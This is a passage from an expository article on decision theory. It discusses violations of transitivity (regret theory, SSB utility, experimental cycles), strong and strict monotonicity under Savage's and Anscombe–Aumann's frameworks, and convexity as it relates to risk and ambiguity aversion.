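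Not every failure of transitivity is a cycle of strict preferences. In one of Fishburn's examples, a person is indifferent between $367 and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, and also between that gamble and $366, but naturally prefers $367 to $366. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic pump does not cover such cases, and credits Gustafsson with the most interesting attempt to extend it. The idea is to build gambles out of the options. Suppose the person prefers x to y but is indifferent between y and z and between z and x, and consider three gambles:

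| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | x | y | z |
| H | y | z | x |
| K | z | x | y |

G gives a better outcome than H in state 1 and an equally good one in the other two states. Likewise, H does better than K in state 3, and K does better than G in state 2. If a gamble is better whenever it does better in one state and equally well in the rest, the three gambles form a strict cycle, and the pump applies. This principle is more demanding than strong monotonicity, which applies only when one act does better than another in every state.

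### Models that allow cycles on purpose

The rule in the opening example is a simple case of regret theory, which David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed separately in 1982. Once the state is known, people compare what they got with what they would have got from the act they turned down, and they are willing to give up some money to avoid a painful comparison. Let pₛ be the probability of state s and aₛ the payoff of a in that state. Then a is at least as good as b if and only if

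Σ pₛ · Q(u(aₛ) − u(bₛ)) ≥ 0,

where u is a utility function and Q(−d) = −Q(d). If Q(d) = d, the formula reduces to SEU. Regret theory assumes that Q grows more than proportionally, so that one large regret can outweigh two small ones. The opening example takes u(x) = x and Q(d) = d|d|. Someone who chooses b over a and then sees state 3 occur has nothing, where a would have paid 20.

Each of the three acts gives an equal chance of 0, 10 and 20, so a person who cared only about the odds would be indifferent among them. A person who feels regret also cares which payoffs occur in the same state. *Rational Intransitive Preferences (2022)* defends preferences that depend on such comparisons. It uses non-linear functions of differences to argue that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

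Pairwise comparisons do not determine what the person should choose from a larger menu. Loomes and Sugden (1987) address this problem in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*. In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, Sugden (1993) derives a form of the theory from axioms similar to Savage's, without transitivity, and lets the preference between two acts depend on the menu. This dependence is reasonable if regret is what matters, because someone who picks a from {a, b, c} can regret passing up b as well as c. In the example, the three acts differ only in how the states are labelled, so a rule that treats equally likely states alike must rank the acts as equally good on the full menu.

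Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility applies the same idea to lotteries with known odds. A function φ(x, y) measures how strongly the person prefers prize x to prize y, with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). The person prefers lottery p to lottery q if and only if

Σ Σ p(x) · q(y) · φ(x, y) > 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of prizes. If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the person maximizes expected utility.

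One of Fishburn's examples has three possible pay rises: 6% with probability 0.90, 8% with probability 0.72 and 10% with probability 0.61. Suppose that differences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points count as 1.2, 3, 6, 8 and 9.8. To compare the chance of 6% with the chance of 8%, treat the two as independent:

- Both pay out with probability 0.90 × 0.72 = 0.648, which contributes 0.648 × (−1.2) = −0.778.
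- Only the 6% rise pays out with probability 0.90 × 0.28 = 0.252, which contributes 0.252 × 6 = 1.512.
- Only the 8% rise pays out with probability 0.10 × 0.72 = 0.072, which contributes 0.072 × (−8) = −0.576.

The total is about 0.158, so the person prefers the chance of 6%. The person also prefers 8% to 10% (a total of 0.046) and 10% to 6% (0.139). The person chooses the better odds between neighbouring options, but the gap between 6% and 10% is large enough to be worth the extra risk. Fishburn thought such a pattern quite reasonable, but acknowledged that rejecting transitivity as a norm was a minority position.

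### Best choices without transitivity

Even with a cycle, a person may have a best choice if they can randomize. Fishburn credits Germain Kreweras with proving in 1961 that, under SSB utility, any finite set of options has a lottery over them that is at least as good as every other lottery over them. The proof treats φ as the payoffs of a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which each side can guarantee breaking even by mixing its moves. In the opening example, the best lottery gives a, b and c equal chances. Compared with a, this lottery is equally likely to tie, win by 200 or lose by 200, so the person is indifferent between the lottery and a. The same is true for b and c. Once the lottery has produced a, however, the person would still rather have c.

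Averaging the payoffs works less well. The equal mixture of a, b and c is (10, 10, 10), which also ties with each of the three. But (9, 9, 12) beats it, because paying 2 more in one state counts 4 in its favor, while paying 1 less in each of the other two counts only 2 against it. (9, 12, 9) and (12, 9, 9) beat it for the same reason. The average of these three acts is (10, 10, 10), so an average can be worse than every act included in it.

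No mixture of a, b and c is best. Taking a small amount from each of two states and adding twice that amount to the third is always an improvement. For any mixture of the three acts, at least one such change produces another mixture of them.

This is compatible with convexity as defined earlier, because that condition compares a mixture of two acts with one of the two. With transitivity, but not without it, the condition implies that the acts at least as good as any given act form a convex set. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, find the same failure in the theory of investment. They consider risk-averse people who satisfy independence and have no strict cycles, but whose preferences may not be fully transitive. Such people still like to diversify between two assets, but not necessarily among three or more.

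Economists who wanted to do without transitivity therefore assumed the convexity of the better-than sets directly. Hugo Sonnenschein proved the basic result in 1971. It applies to a closed and bounded menu that contains every mixture of its members, under two assumptions:

- For every act x, the acts strictly better than x form a convex set.
- If y is strictly better than x, it is also strictly better than every act close enough to x.

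The menu then contains an act that no other act on it beats.

To see why, let F(y) be the set of acts on the menu that y does not beat. By the second assumption, this set is closed. Given any finite number of acts and any mixture x of them, at least one of the acts must fail to beat x. Otherwise x would be a mixture of acts better than x and so, by the first assumption, better than itself. Every mixture of the chosen acts therefore lies in F(y) for at least one of them, and the same holds for any smaller selection. By a theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz, closed sets that cover the mixtures in this way have a point in common. Because the menu is closed and bounded, this extends from finitely many acts to all of them, so some act lies in every F(y), and nothing on the menu beats it.

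A different rule shows that this can happen even when there is a cycle. For payoffs between 0 and 20, let the score of x against y be

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − (y₁ + y₂ + y₃) + [x₁(y₃ − y₂) + x₂(y₁ − y₃) + x₃(y₂ − y₁)] / 40,

and let x beat y if the score is positive. The rule is artificial, but it still makes a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, each by 7.5. Swapping x and y reverses the sign of the score, so the preference is complete. For a fixed y, the score is linear in x and rises with each payoff, so the preference is strongly monotone and its better-than sets are convex. Here (10, 10, 10) scores exactly zero against every mixture of a, b and c, and is therefore a best choice among them. Transitivity does not follow even from the stronger kind of convexity.

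Wayne Shafer applied this approach to consumers in 1974. He proved that a continuous function of two bundles, positive when the first is better, can represent any continuous and strictly convex preference, transitive or not (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, 2024). A consumer with such a preference has exactly one best bundle in each budget, and it changes continuously with prices. In the same year, Andreu Mas-Colell proved that guaranteeing a market equilibrium doesn't require consumers' preferences to be complete or transitive, as long as they are continuous and have convex better-than sets. These results require menus that contain all mixtures, so they apply to someone who can buy any level of insurance cover but not to someone choosing among three fixed policies.

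### Do people's preferences cycle?

Early experiments found cycles that did not look random. In 1954, Kenneth May asked 62 students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners, who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Fishburn reports that 17 of the students, or 27%, made circular choices. Random choice would have produced about 8 cycles in each direction, but all 17 went in the same direction. In each comparison, these students chose the partner who was ahead on two of the three qualities.

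In 1969, Amos Tversky found cycles in people's choices between gambles. The gambles ranged from $5.00 with a probability of 7/24 to $4.00 with a probability of 11/24, in steps of 25 cents and 1/24. Some people chose the larger prize whenever they compared neighbouring gambles, whose odds looked similar, but chose the better odds when they compared the two gambles at the ends of the range.

Cycles also appear when people both choose between gambles and price them. Fishburn asked several groups about a 90% chance of $30 and a 30% chance of $100. Most people preferred the first gamble but priced it at about $25 and the second at about $27. If the prices reflect preferences, this is a cycle, because the person prefers the first gamble to the second, finds the second as good as $27, and finds the first as good as only $25. But people may use different methods for pricing and choosing.

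Later experiments found cycles in the direction that regret theory predicts, but their cause is disputed. Humphrey argues that some of the evidence fits event-splitting better, meaning that people give a payoff more weight when it is listed under two states instead of one. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) measured each participant's regret and tendency to ignore small differences, then offered choices in which those measurements predicted a cycle. They observed only a few cycles. Participants did depart from expected utility, and Baillon and colleagues suspect that the cause lies within each act, not in comparisons between acts as intransitive models assume.

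Random error makes all such evidence hard to interpret. Researchers often ask people to make the same choices many times, and count a cycle when someone chooses x over y, y over z and z over x at least half the time in each case. But a person whose preferences are always transitive can produce this pattern. Suppose they are equally likely on each occasion to rank the options, from best to worst, as x, y, z or y, z, x or z, x, y. They will then make each of the three choices two thirds of the time. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum argued in 2020 and 2023 that changing preferences of this kind, combined with mistakes, could explain cycles that other researchers had reported in 2018.

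Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to get around this problem. People choose more slowly, and make more mistakes, when they are close to indifferent, so if a person really prefers x to y, their choices of y should tend to be slow. The test requires that, for every time limit, the person chooses x within the limit at least as often as they choose y within it. When this holds, x must rank at least as high as y in every model in a very broad class, with or without transitivity. One participant chose gamble A ($400 with a 41% chance) over B ($425 with a 38% chance) 65% of the time, B over C ($450 with a 35% chance) 90% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. The response times confirmed all three preferences, which form a cycle.

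The researchers applied the test to two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 participants. On average, it established every preference in 21% of the possible circuits of gambles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these circuits, 19% in the first experiment and 14% in the second were cycles for the average participant. Cycles were much more common when counted by person. In the first experiment, everyone for whom the test could settle at least one circuit had at least one cycle, as did at least half of the participants in the second. Most often, people accepted a series of small trade-offs between prize and probability, then undid them in one large step, much as Tversky had found.

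Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence of intransitive preferences, but the numbers probably overstate how common such preferences are. The theorem behind the test applies to exact choice frequencies, whereas the second experiment estimates each frequency from only 20 choices. Someone choosing at random would have about a one-in-four chance of picking a given option at least 12 times out of 20. The test also assumes that, for any two gambles, people either prefer one or are indifferent. Some of the cycles may therefore come from people who, like some of Nielsen and Rigotti's participants, have no settled ranking of the gambles.

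## Strong monotonicity: preferring an act that pays more in every state

A money pump leaves a person with less in every state than they started with. That counts against their preferences only if having less in every state is worse, so the money-pump argument for transitivity relies on strong monotonicity. Few people object to the condition, because if act a pays more than act b in every state, nothing a person could learn about the state would give them a reason to switch from a to b.

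The case for strong monotonicity assumes that the choice of act does not affect which state occurs. Suppose a driver can pay 10 for a guarded car park or park on the street for free. If the states are "someone steals the car" and "nobody steals it", parking on the street leaves the driver 10 richer in both. The driver may still sensibly pay, because the guard makes theft less likely. These states are poorly chosen, since the driver partly controls which one occurs. If the states are instead "a thief is nearby tonight" and "no thief is nearby tonight", parking on the street no longer leaves the driver richer in both.

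### Better everywhere or better somewhere

Authors use the word "monotonicity" for at least three conditions on money acts:

- **Weak monotonicity:** if a pays at least as much as b in every state, then a ≽ b.
- **Strong monotonicity:** if a pays more than b in every state, then a ≻ b.
- **Strict monotonicity:** if a pays at least as much as b in every state and more in at least one, then a ≻ b. Rigotti and colleagues use this version, as do Echenique and Pourbabaee.

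Some simple rules for ranking acts with two equally likely states show how far the conditions differ.

| Rule | Weak | Strong | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average payoff is better | yes | yes | yes |
| Higher minimum payoff is better | yes | yes | no |
| All acts are equally good | yes | no | no |
| More in state 1 is better; ties go to the act with less in state 2 | no | yes | no |

Strict monotonicity implies the other two conditions, but strong monotonicity does not imply weak monotonicity, even together with completeness, transitivity and convexity. The rule in the last row satisfies all four of Whitmeyer's conditions but ranks (5, 3) above (5, 4). It ranks acts by their payoff in state 1 and breaks ties in favor of the lower payoff in state 2, so it is complete and transitive. It is strongly monotone because an act that pays more in both states pays more in state 1 and therefore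 ranks higher.

Convexity can be checked in two cases. If a is better than b because it pays more in state 1, every mixture of the two that includes some of a also pays more than b in state 1. If a and b tie in state 1 and a pays no more than b in state 2, every mixture also ties with b in state 1 and pays no more than b in state 2. In both cases, the mixture is at least as good as b.

Continuity excludes this rule. The person prefers (5 + ε, 4) to (5, 3) for every positive ε, so under continuity they must find (5, 4) at least as good as (5, 3). The same argument applies whenever an act a pays at least as much as b in every state. Adding a positive ε to a's payoff in every state gives an act that pays more than b in every state, so the person prefers it to b. As ε shrinks to zero, continuity makes a at least as good as b.

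### Does a payoff mean the same in every state?

When acts pay money, these conditions assume that more money is better in every state, but not that it is equally useful in every state. Someone who needs money more after an accident can value (x, y) at p·v(x) + (1 − p)·w(y), with different increasing functions v and w, and still satisfy all three. Whitmeyer points out that the main result for expected-utility maximizers with two available acts also holds when utility differs between states.

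Consequences other than money raise a harder problem. Savage's third postulate, which Machina and Siniscalchi call "Eventwise Monotonicity", covers consequences of any kind. If a person prefers consequence x to consequence y, the postulate requires that replacing y with x on any non-null event improve an act. An event is a set of states, and it is null if changing what an act yields there never affects the person's preferences. Someone who generally prefers an umbrella to sunglasses, but prefers the sunglasses if the sun shines, violates this postulate without making any mistake.

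In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) prove that the postulate is equivalent to a dominance condition when preferences are complete and transitive. The condition compares two acts, a and b, when the states can be divided into finitely many events on which each act has a constant consequence. If a's consequence is at least as good as b's on every event, a must be at least as good as b. If a's consequence is also better on some non-null event, a must be better than b. Baccelli and Hartmann note that dominance, which theorists usually treat as uncontroversial, is as open to question as the requirement that rational people rank consequences the same way in every state.

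Under maxmin expected utility, an act that pays at least as much as another in every state is always at least as good, but it is not always better when it also pays more in a non-null state. For example, a person who judges an act by its lowest payoff is indifferent between (4, 6) and (4, 5). State 2 is not null for this person, since they prefer (10, 3) to (10, 2).

An SEU maximizer needs only a much weaker assumption than monotonicity. By Savage's second postulate, if two acts pay the same in some states, changing that shared payoff does not affect their ranking. One can therefore compare (8, 1) with (6, 1) by replacing the shared 1 with 6 and comparing (8, 6) with (6, 6). The lowest payoff of (8, 6) is at least as high as the highest payoff of (6, 6), a relation known as obvious dominance. Baccelli and Hartmann show that obvious dominance, with a suitable clause for strict preference,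 can replace the third postulate in Savage's theorem. Someone who has given up the second postulate because of Ellsberg's urns cannot use this argument and has to assume monotonicity directly.

### Rules that penalize too much

Strong monotonicity does not follow from the other three conditions. Suppose a person values an act at its mean payoff minus its variance, and the two states are equally likely. The act (1, 11) has a mean of 6 and a variance of 25, since each payoff is 5 away from the mean, so it scores 6 − 25 = −19. The act (0, 0) scores 0. The person therefore prefers (0, 0) to (1, 11), even though (1, 11) pays more in both states.

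Their preferences are complete and transitive, because every act has a numerical score. They are also convex, because a mixture of two acts scores at least the weighted average of the acts' scores. The mixture's mean is the weighted average of the two means, and its variance is at most the weighted average of the two variances.

The rule violates monotonicity when the payoffs are more than 1 apart. If the gap is d, the variance is d²/4, and raising the higher payoff by a small amount δ adds δ/2 to the mean but about dδ/2 to the variance. When d exceeds 1, the rule therefore ranks the act lower after the raise. Multiplying the variance by some θ < 1 raises the threshold to 1/θ but does not remove it. The rule can still be a reasonable approximation for choosing among acts whose payoffs lie close together.

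A penalty for spread does not always cause this problem. With two equally likely states, the standard deviation is half the gap between the payoffs, so subtracting it from the mean leaves the lower payoff. This is the cautious rule, which is strongly monotone. Subtracting the standard deviation twice gives (1, 11) a score of 6 − 10 = −4, and the rule is no longer strongly monotone.

Gu and Chan (2024), in *Complexity Aversion*, subtract a different penalty from expected utility, one that grows as an act's payoffs divide the states more finely. Suppose three states are equally likely, utility is linear, and the penalty is 0 for a sure payoff and 3 for an act with three different payoffs. Then (3, 4, 5) scores 4 − 3 = 1 and (2, 2, 2) scores 2, so the second act is preferred although it pays less in every state. As real-world evidence of complexity aversion, Gu and Chan cite studies in which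 life insurance agents tended to recommend dominated products and brokers advised customers to buy dominated bonds. These studies are weak evidence about the customers' preferences, because a seller may earn more from the worse product.

### Monotonicity when some probabilities are known

If a person accepts probabilities for the states, they can compare acts solely by how likely each payoff is. One gamble stochastically dominates another, in the definition used by Birnbaum and Thompson (1996), if, for every amount, it is no more likely to pay less than that amount. With equally likely states, (10, 1) stochastically dominates (0, 9), although it pays less in state 2. An act that pays at least as much as another in every state stochastically dominates it whatever the probabilities, so anyone who respects stochastic dominance is weakly monotone. The reverse does not hold, because regret-based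 preferences can be strongly monotone and still cycle among acts that offer the same chance of each payoff. Someone who has no probabilities for the states, as may be the case with Ellsberg's unknown urn, cannot use stochastic dominance to compare acts.

In the Anscombe–Aumann setting, an act pays a lottery in each state. Monotonicity requires that if a person finds act a's lottery at least as good as act b's in every state, they also find a at least as good as b. *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question* (Li, Rohde and Wakker, 2026) gives an example that casts doubt on this condition. Two horses race, nobody knows the odds, and the person is indifferent between 4 for sure and a fair coin toss for 8 or nothing.

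| Act | Horse 1, heads | Horse 1, tails | Horse 2, heads | Horse 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Whichever horse wins, each act yields either 4 or the coin toss, and the person finds these two equally good. Anscombe–Aumann monotonicity therefore requires the person to find all three acts equally good. But the chance of getting nothing is 0 with A and one half with B, and with C it could be anywhere between, depending on how likely each horse is to win. Someone who dislikes ambiguity could reasonably like C least. Strong monotonicity over the four columns allows this, because no act in the table pays more than another in every column.

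One could also apply monotonicity to the coin, by asking what the person would prefer once they knew how it had landed. Suppose they are indifferent between a bet on horse 1 and a bet on horse 2, and consider a hedge that bets on horse 1 after heads and on horse 2 after tails. After heads, they would be equally happy with a bet on horse 2, so by monotonicity over the coin the hedge is as good as a bet on horse 2. But the hedge has a 50% chance of winning whichever horse wins, so by monotonicity over the horses it is as good as a bet on the coin. By transitivity, the bet on horse 2 is as good as the bet on the coin, which rules out ambiguity aversion.

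Li and colleagues trace the conflict to a mathematical result from 1948. If preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and strictly monotone in money, and also monotone over both the coin and the horses, then the value of an act must be a sum of separate terms, one for each cell in its row of the table. Anscombe–Aumann models of ambiguity keep monotonicity over the horses and give it up over the coin. Li and colleagues would do the reverse. Because the coin's odds are known, they find it more plausible that what happens after heads doesn't affect preferences about what happens after tails.

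Ghili and Klibanoff (2018), in *Ellsberg behavior*, study a condition with a similar name, Monotonicity in Mixtures, which says that when an act improves, putting more weight on it in a mixture should become more attractive. The cautious person can also violate this condition. When they mix (1, 0) with (0, 1), equal weights maximize the lowest payoff. If the first act improves to (2, 0), giving it weight λ yields (2λ, 1 − λ), and the best weight falls to one third because they need less of that act to get the same payoff in state 1. This does not conflict with strong monotonicity, which compares acts and does not restrict how the best mixture changes.

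### States with probability zero

A subjective expected utility maximizer who is certain of state 1 is indifferent between (4, 6) and (4, 5), and so violates strict monotonicity. They still satisfy strong monotonicity, because when there are finitely many states, at least one has positive probability, and a higher payoff there raises expected utility.

Strong monotonicity can also fail in Savage's own model, which has infinitely many states. His postulates imply that one can divide any event with positive probability into less probable parts. A single state has no parts, so every state must have probability zero. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that the postulates guarantee only finite additivity, meaning that the probabilities of finitely many separate events add up. *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (Wakker, 1993)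 shows that additivity over infinitely many events cannot hold in general in Savage's model.

Number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose each has probability zero. Let act a pay 1/n in state n and act b pay nothing, so that a strictly dominates b. With linear utility, the expected utility of a must be zero:

1. Choose any number N. The first N states together have probability zero, so they add nothing to the expected utility of a.
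2. In every other state, a pays at most 1/(N + 1), so its expected utility is at most 1/(N + 1).
3. This holds for every N, and the only non-negative number that small is zero.

The person is therefore indifferent between a and b. A recent forum post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, proves that every preference satisfying Savage's postulates on a countable set of states produces such a tie. For larger sets, the proof also needs the axiom of constructibility from set theory. Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, had already constructed an example in which someone is willing to exchange an act for one certain to turn out worse.

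Wakker also shows that weak monotonicity always still holds, and that strong monotonicity still holds for acts with finitely many different outcomes. If both acts have finitely many outcomes and a is better in every state, there is a smallest gain in utility, and a's expected utility is higher by at least that much. In the example, there is no smallest gain. For any positive amount, however small, the person is sure that a will pay less, so the indifference is less strange than it first sounds.

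One remedy is to require probabilities to add up over infinitely many events too. *On rereading Savage* credits Villegas with a continuity condition that ensures this. Some sets of states then have no probability, whereas Savage wanted every set to have one. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* (2014) instead applies a version of Savage's third postulate to every non-empty event, and suggests giving null events infinitely small but positive probabilities. Neither remedy is necessary for acts that pay money in finitely many states.

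### Do people choose dominated acts?

People rarely choose a dominated option when they can see the dominance. In 1986, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 88 people to choose between two lotteries that depended on the colour of a marble:

| | White (90%) | Red (6%) | Green (1%) | Blue (1%) | Yellow (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $45 | $30 | −$15 | −$15 |
| B | $0 | $45 | $45 | −$10 | −$15 |

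Everyone chose B. Tversky and Kahneman then combined equal payoffs. A now offered a 6% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of winning $30 and a 3% chance of losing $15, while B offered a 7% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of losing $10 and a 2% chance of losing $15. The odds of each payoff were the same as before, but 58% of a second group of 124 people chose A. In this form, A seems to have two ways to win and one to lose, while B seems to have one way to win and two to lose.

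Birnbaum found a way to construct gambles that produces even more violations. It starts with a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. Changing half of the 10% into a chance of $14 improves the gamble, and changing 5 points of the 90% into a chance of $90 worsens it. In an experiment Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete published in 1998, about 70% of students preferred the worsened gamble to the improved one. When later experiments listed both gambles in matching parts, only about one choice in ten was a violation. Sharma and Vadovic (2010), in *Axiom of Monotonicity*, observed no violations when the states were simple to work out, but significant violations when they were more obscure.

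People probably wouldn't stand by these choices once someone showed them the matching parts, so the results are better evidence of how people read gambles than of what they want. Kahneman and Tversky still considered it a defect that their original prospect theory could favour dominated gambles, and they corrected this in 1992.

People can also violate dominance when they price one gamble at a time. In experiments in 1992, people put a higher price on a gamble with a 95% chance of $96 and a 5% chance of nothing than on one with a 95% chance of $96 and a 5% chance of $24. They rarely make this mistake when they choose between the two side by side.

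The "uncertainty effect" is a more disputed case. In 2006, Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu reported that people would pay about $26 on average for a $50 gift certificate, but only about $16 for a lottery that paid either a $50 or a $100 certificate. The lottery is never worse than the sure certificate and is better half the time. In 2009, Ondřej Rydval and colleagues found little sign of the effect when they described the lottery more clearly, and Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen attributed it to participants who had misunderstood the lottery. But Uri Simonsohn reproduced the effect the same year among people who had passed a comprehension test. Later work found that the effect depended on wording, with people paying less when the seller called the offer a lottery ticket or a gamble. Some of them may have been reacting to the oddness of the offer rather than its payoffs.

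None of these examples has an option that pays less than the other in every state, so strong monotonicity alone does not rule out the choices. But strong monotonicity and continuity together imply weak monotonicity, which does rule out paying more for a sure $50 certificate than for the lottery.

Violations of Anscombe–Aumann monotonicity are harder to dismiss as misreading. Schneider and Schonger's *An Experimental Test of the Anscombe–Aumann Monotonicity Axiom* adapts a problem from Maurice Allais, in which many people choose a sure prize over a larger, risky one but reverse their choice when neither prize is sure. Under the axiom, the ranking of two lotteries in one state cannot depend on what the other states pay. But a sure prize in one state gives complete certainty only if the other states pay the same prize, so a person who particularly values certainty may rank the lotteries differently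 depending on what the other states pay.

Violations were frequent and systematic both in the laboratory and among online workers who faced a natural source of uncertainty. A third study suggested that the attraction of certainty plays a major role. In Schneider and Schonger's 2017 working paper of the same title, the most common pattern of choices violated the axiom, and violations were about as common as violations of independence. Li and colleagues cite further evidence from an experiment by Oechssler and Roomets, in which many people followed monotonicity over the known odds even though the display encouraged them to think about one horse at a time.

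## Convexity: valuing averages of acts

A $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black, both on Ellsberg's unknown urn, are the acts (100, 0) and (0, 100), with red as the first state. Their even mixture is (50, 50), which pays $50 for sure. If a person is indifferent between the two bets, convexity requires the sure $50 to be at least as good as either bet.

The mixture removes the uncertainty because each bet pays in the state where the other does not, which is called hedging. Some other mixtures provide no hedge. Suppose a person follows maxmin expected utility, has linear utility, and puts the chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6. The acts (100, 0) and (60, 20) both pay more on red. They are worth 40 and 36, and their even mixture, (80, 10), is worth 38, halfway between. The two bets on opposite colours are worth 40 each, but their even mixture is worth 50.

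### Looking only at the best payoff

Not everyone wants a hedge. A traveller who needs $100 for the last train home has little use for a sure $50. In an extreme case, a person ranks acts by their highest payoff. This ranking is complete and transitive because it compares acts by a single number. It is also strongly monotone, because if a pays more than b in every state, it does so in the state where b pays most, and a's highest payoff is therefore greater than b's. But the ranking is not convex, because the highest payoff is $100 for each of the two bets and only $50 for their mixture.

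On the plane, the acts at least as good as (100, 0) are the points with at least one coordinate of 100 or more. Except at its endpoints, the straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100) lies outside this region, in the lower left of the plane. The rule satisfies the opposite of convexity, which Machina and Siniscalchi call Uncertainty Appeal: if a is at least as good as b, then a is also at least as good as every mixture of the two.

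A money pump cannot exploit this person, because their preferences do not cycle. They also never choose an act when another on the menu pays more in every state. The main arguments for transitivity and strong monotonicity therefore do not support convexity. Convexity is easier to defend as a description of cautious people than as a requirement of rationality.

### Schmeidler's condition and three kinds of mixing

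David Schmeidler linked convexity to ambiguity in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). In the Anscombe–Aumann setting, he called a person uncertainty averse if their preferences satisfy convexity.

Mixing in that setting averages odds instead of money, so the even mixture of the two bets gives an even chance of $100 whichever colour comes up. The mixture is therefore as good as a bet on an urn with 50 balls of each colour. Someone who likes both colours equally but prefers the known urn will prefer the mixture to either bet. Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, quotes Schmeidler's interpretation: "substituting objective mixing for subjective mixing makes the decision-maker better off."

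Discussions of convexity often run together three operations:

- Averaging payoffs within each state turns the two bets into a sure $50. This is the mixing in Whitmeyer's version of convexity.
- Tossing a coin to choose between the bets leaves the person with $100 or nothing, and never $50.
- Mixing two lotteries with known odds gives each prize the average of its two probabilities. No unknown urn is involved.

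The order of the coin toss and the draw can matter, as order did in the example with two horses. If the toss comes first, the person is left with an ordinary bet on the unknown urn. If the draw comes first, as in the Anscombe–Aumann setting, the coin gives an even chance of winning whatever the colour. Howard Raiffa used the coin in 1961 to argue against ambiguity aversion. He argued that anyone can turn a bet on the unknown urn into an even chance by tossing a coin to pick the colour, so there seems to be no reason to pay more for the known urn. A person can accept this argument and still be uncertainty averse in Schmeidler's sense, because they may value the coin for removing the ambiguity.

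Convexity over lotteries with known odds is a separate condition. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so an expected-utility maximizer who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between each of them and any mixture of the two, however risk-averse they are. Someone who strictly prefers the mixture likes randomization itself, which violates expected utility.

### Risk and ambiguity as sources of convexity

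Under SEU, convexity over money comes from concave utility. Concave utility is enough, for the reason given for Bewley's model. For the converse, take two equally likely states and any two payoffs x and y. The person is indifferent between (x, y) and (y, x), whose even mixture pays (x + y)/2 for sure. Convexity therefore requires

u((x + y)/2) ≥ ½u(x) + ½u(y),

and an increasing function that satisfies this for all x and y is concave. If instead the person is certain of one state, convexity holds whatever the shape of u, because only one payoff matters.

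So a person may prefer the sure $50 to both bets just because they dislike risk. For each of six people, the table gives the sure amount they would find as good as each option. The SEU maximizers think red and black are equally likely. The others value each option by its lowest expected utility over chances of red from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Person | Bet on either colour | Known even chance of $100 | (50, 50) |
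|---|---|---|---|
| SEU, u(x) = x | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| SEU, u(x) = √x | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| SEU, u(x) = x² | 71 | 71 | 50 |
| Lowest expected utility, u(x) = x | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Lowest expected utility, u(x) = √x | 16 | 25 | 50 |
| Lowest expected utility, u(x) = x² | 63 | 71 | 50 |

Convexity over money depends on how the first column of numbers compares with the last, and Schmeidler's condition depends on how the first compares with the second. The person in the second row doesn't dislike ambiguity but gains a great deal from averaging payoffs. The person in the last row dislikes ambiguity, since the unknown urn costs them about 8, but their liking for risk is stronger, so their preferences violate convexity over money.

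*Risk Sharing in the Small and in the Large* (Ghirardato and Siniscalchi, 2014) describes a form shared by most models of ambiguity. The person converts each payoff into utility using a function u, then applies a function I to the resulting list of utilities. Schmeidler's condition amounts to I being quasi-concave. If u is also concave, preferences are convex over money. When two acts are averaged state by state, the concavity of u means that the utility of the averaged payoff in every state is at least the average of the two utilities. Since I increases with utility, the averaged act is worth at least as much as the list of average utilities, and by quasi-concavity that list is worth at least as much as the worse of the two acts.

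Strong dislike of risk does not always offset a liking for ambiguity. Suppose that u(x) = √x and the person uses the highest expected utility over the same range of chances. Each $100 bet has a value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as $36 for sure, so they prefer the sure $50. But they value (51, 49) at 0.6√51 + 0.4√49 ≈ 7.085 and (50, 50) at 7.071. By symmetry, (49, 51) has the same value as (51, 49), so they prefer both acts to their even mixture, (50, 50). When the stakes are small, the loss from risk is too small to offset the gain from using the more favorable probabilities.

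Without expected utility, dislike of risk doesn't guarantee convexity over money either. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi adapt an example from Eddie Dekel, in which a person knows the probabilities and cares about both the expected utility and the expected payoff of an act. Suppose that two states are equally likely, utility is u(x) = 12.5 − 30/(1 + x), and the person values an act at e^(2E) + e^(2M), where E is its expected utility and M is its expected payoff.

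| Act | M | E | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 5 | 3.5 | 23,123 |
| (2, 5) | 3.5 | 5 | 23,123 |
| (1.5, 7) | 4.25 | 4.625 | 15,319 |

This person dislikes risk in the usual sense, since spreading out the payoffs without changing their average lowers E and leaves M unchanged. But the formula gives a high value to an act that does very well on one measure, and the mixture does only moderately well on both, so the person prefers either of the original acts to the average of the two.

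### Epstein's objection

Larry Epstein argues that theorists have applied Schmeidler's condition outside the setting where it makes sense. In that setting, the condition compares a person's attitude to an urn whose contents are unknown with their attitude to a lottery whose odds are known. When acts pay money and an observer sees only choices among such acts, there are no lotteries to compare with, and convexity may be little evidence of whether the person dislikes ambiguity.

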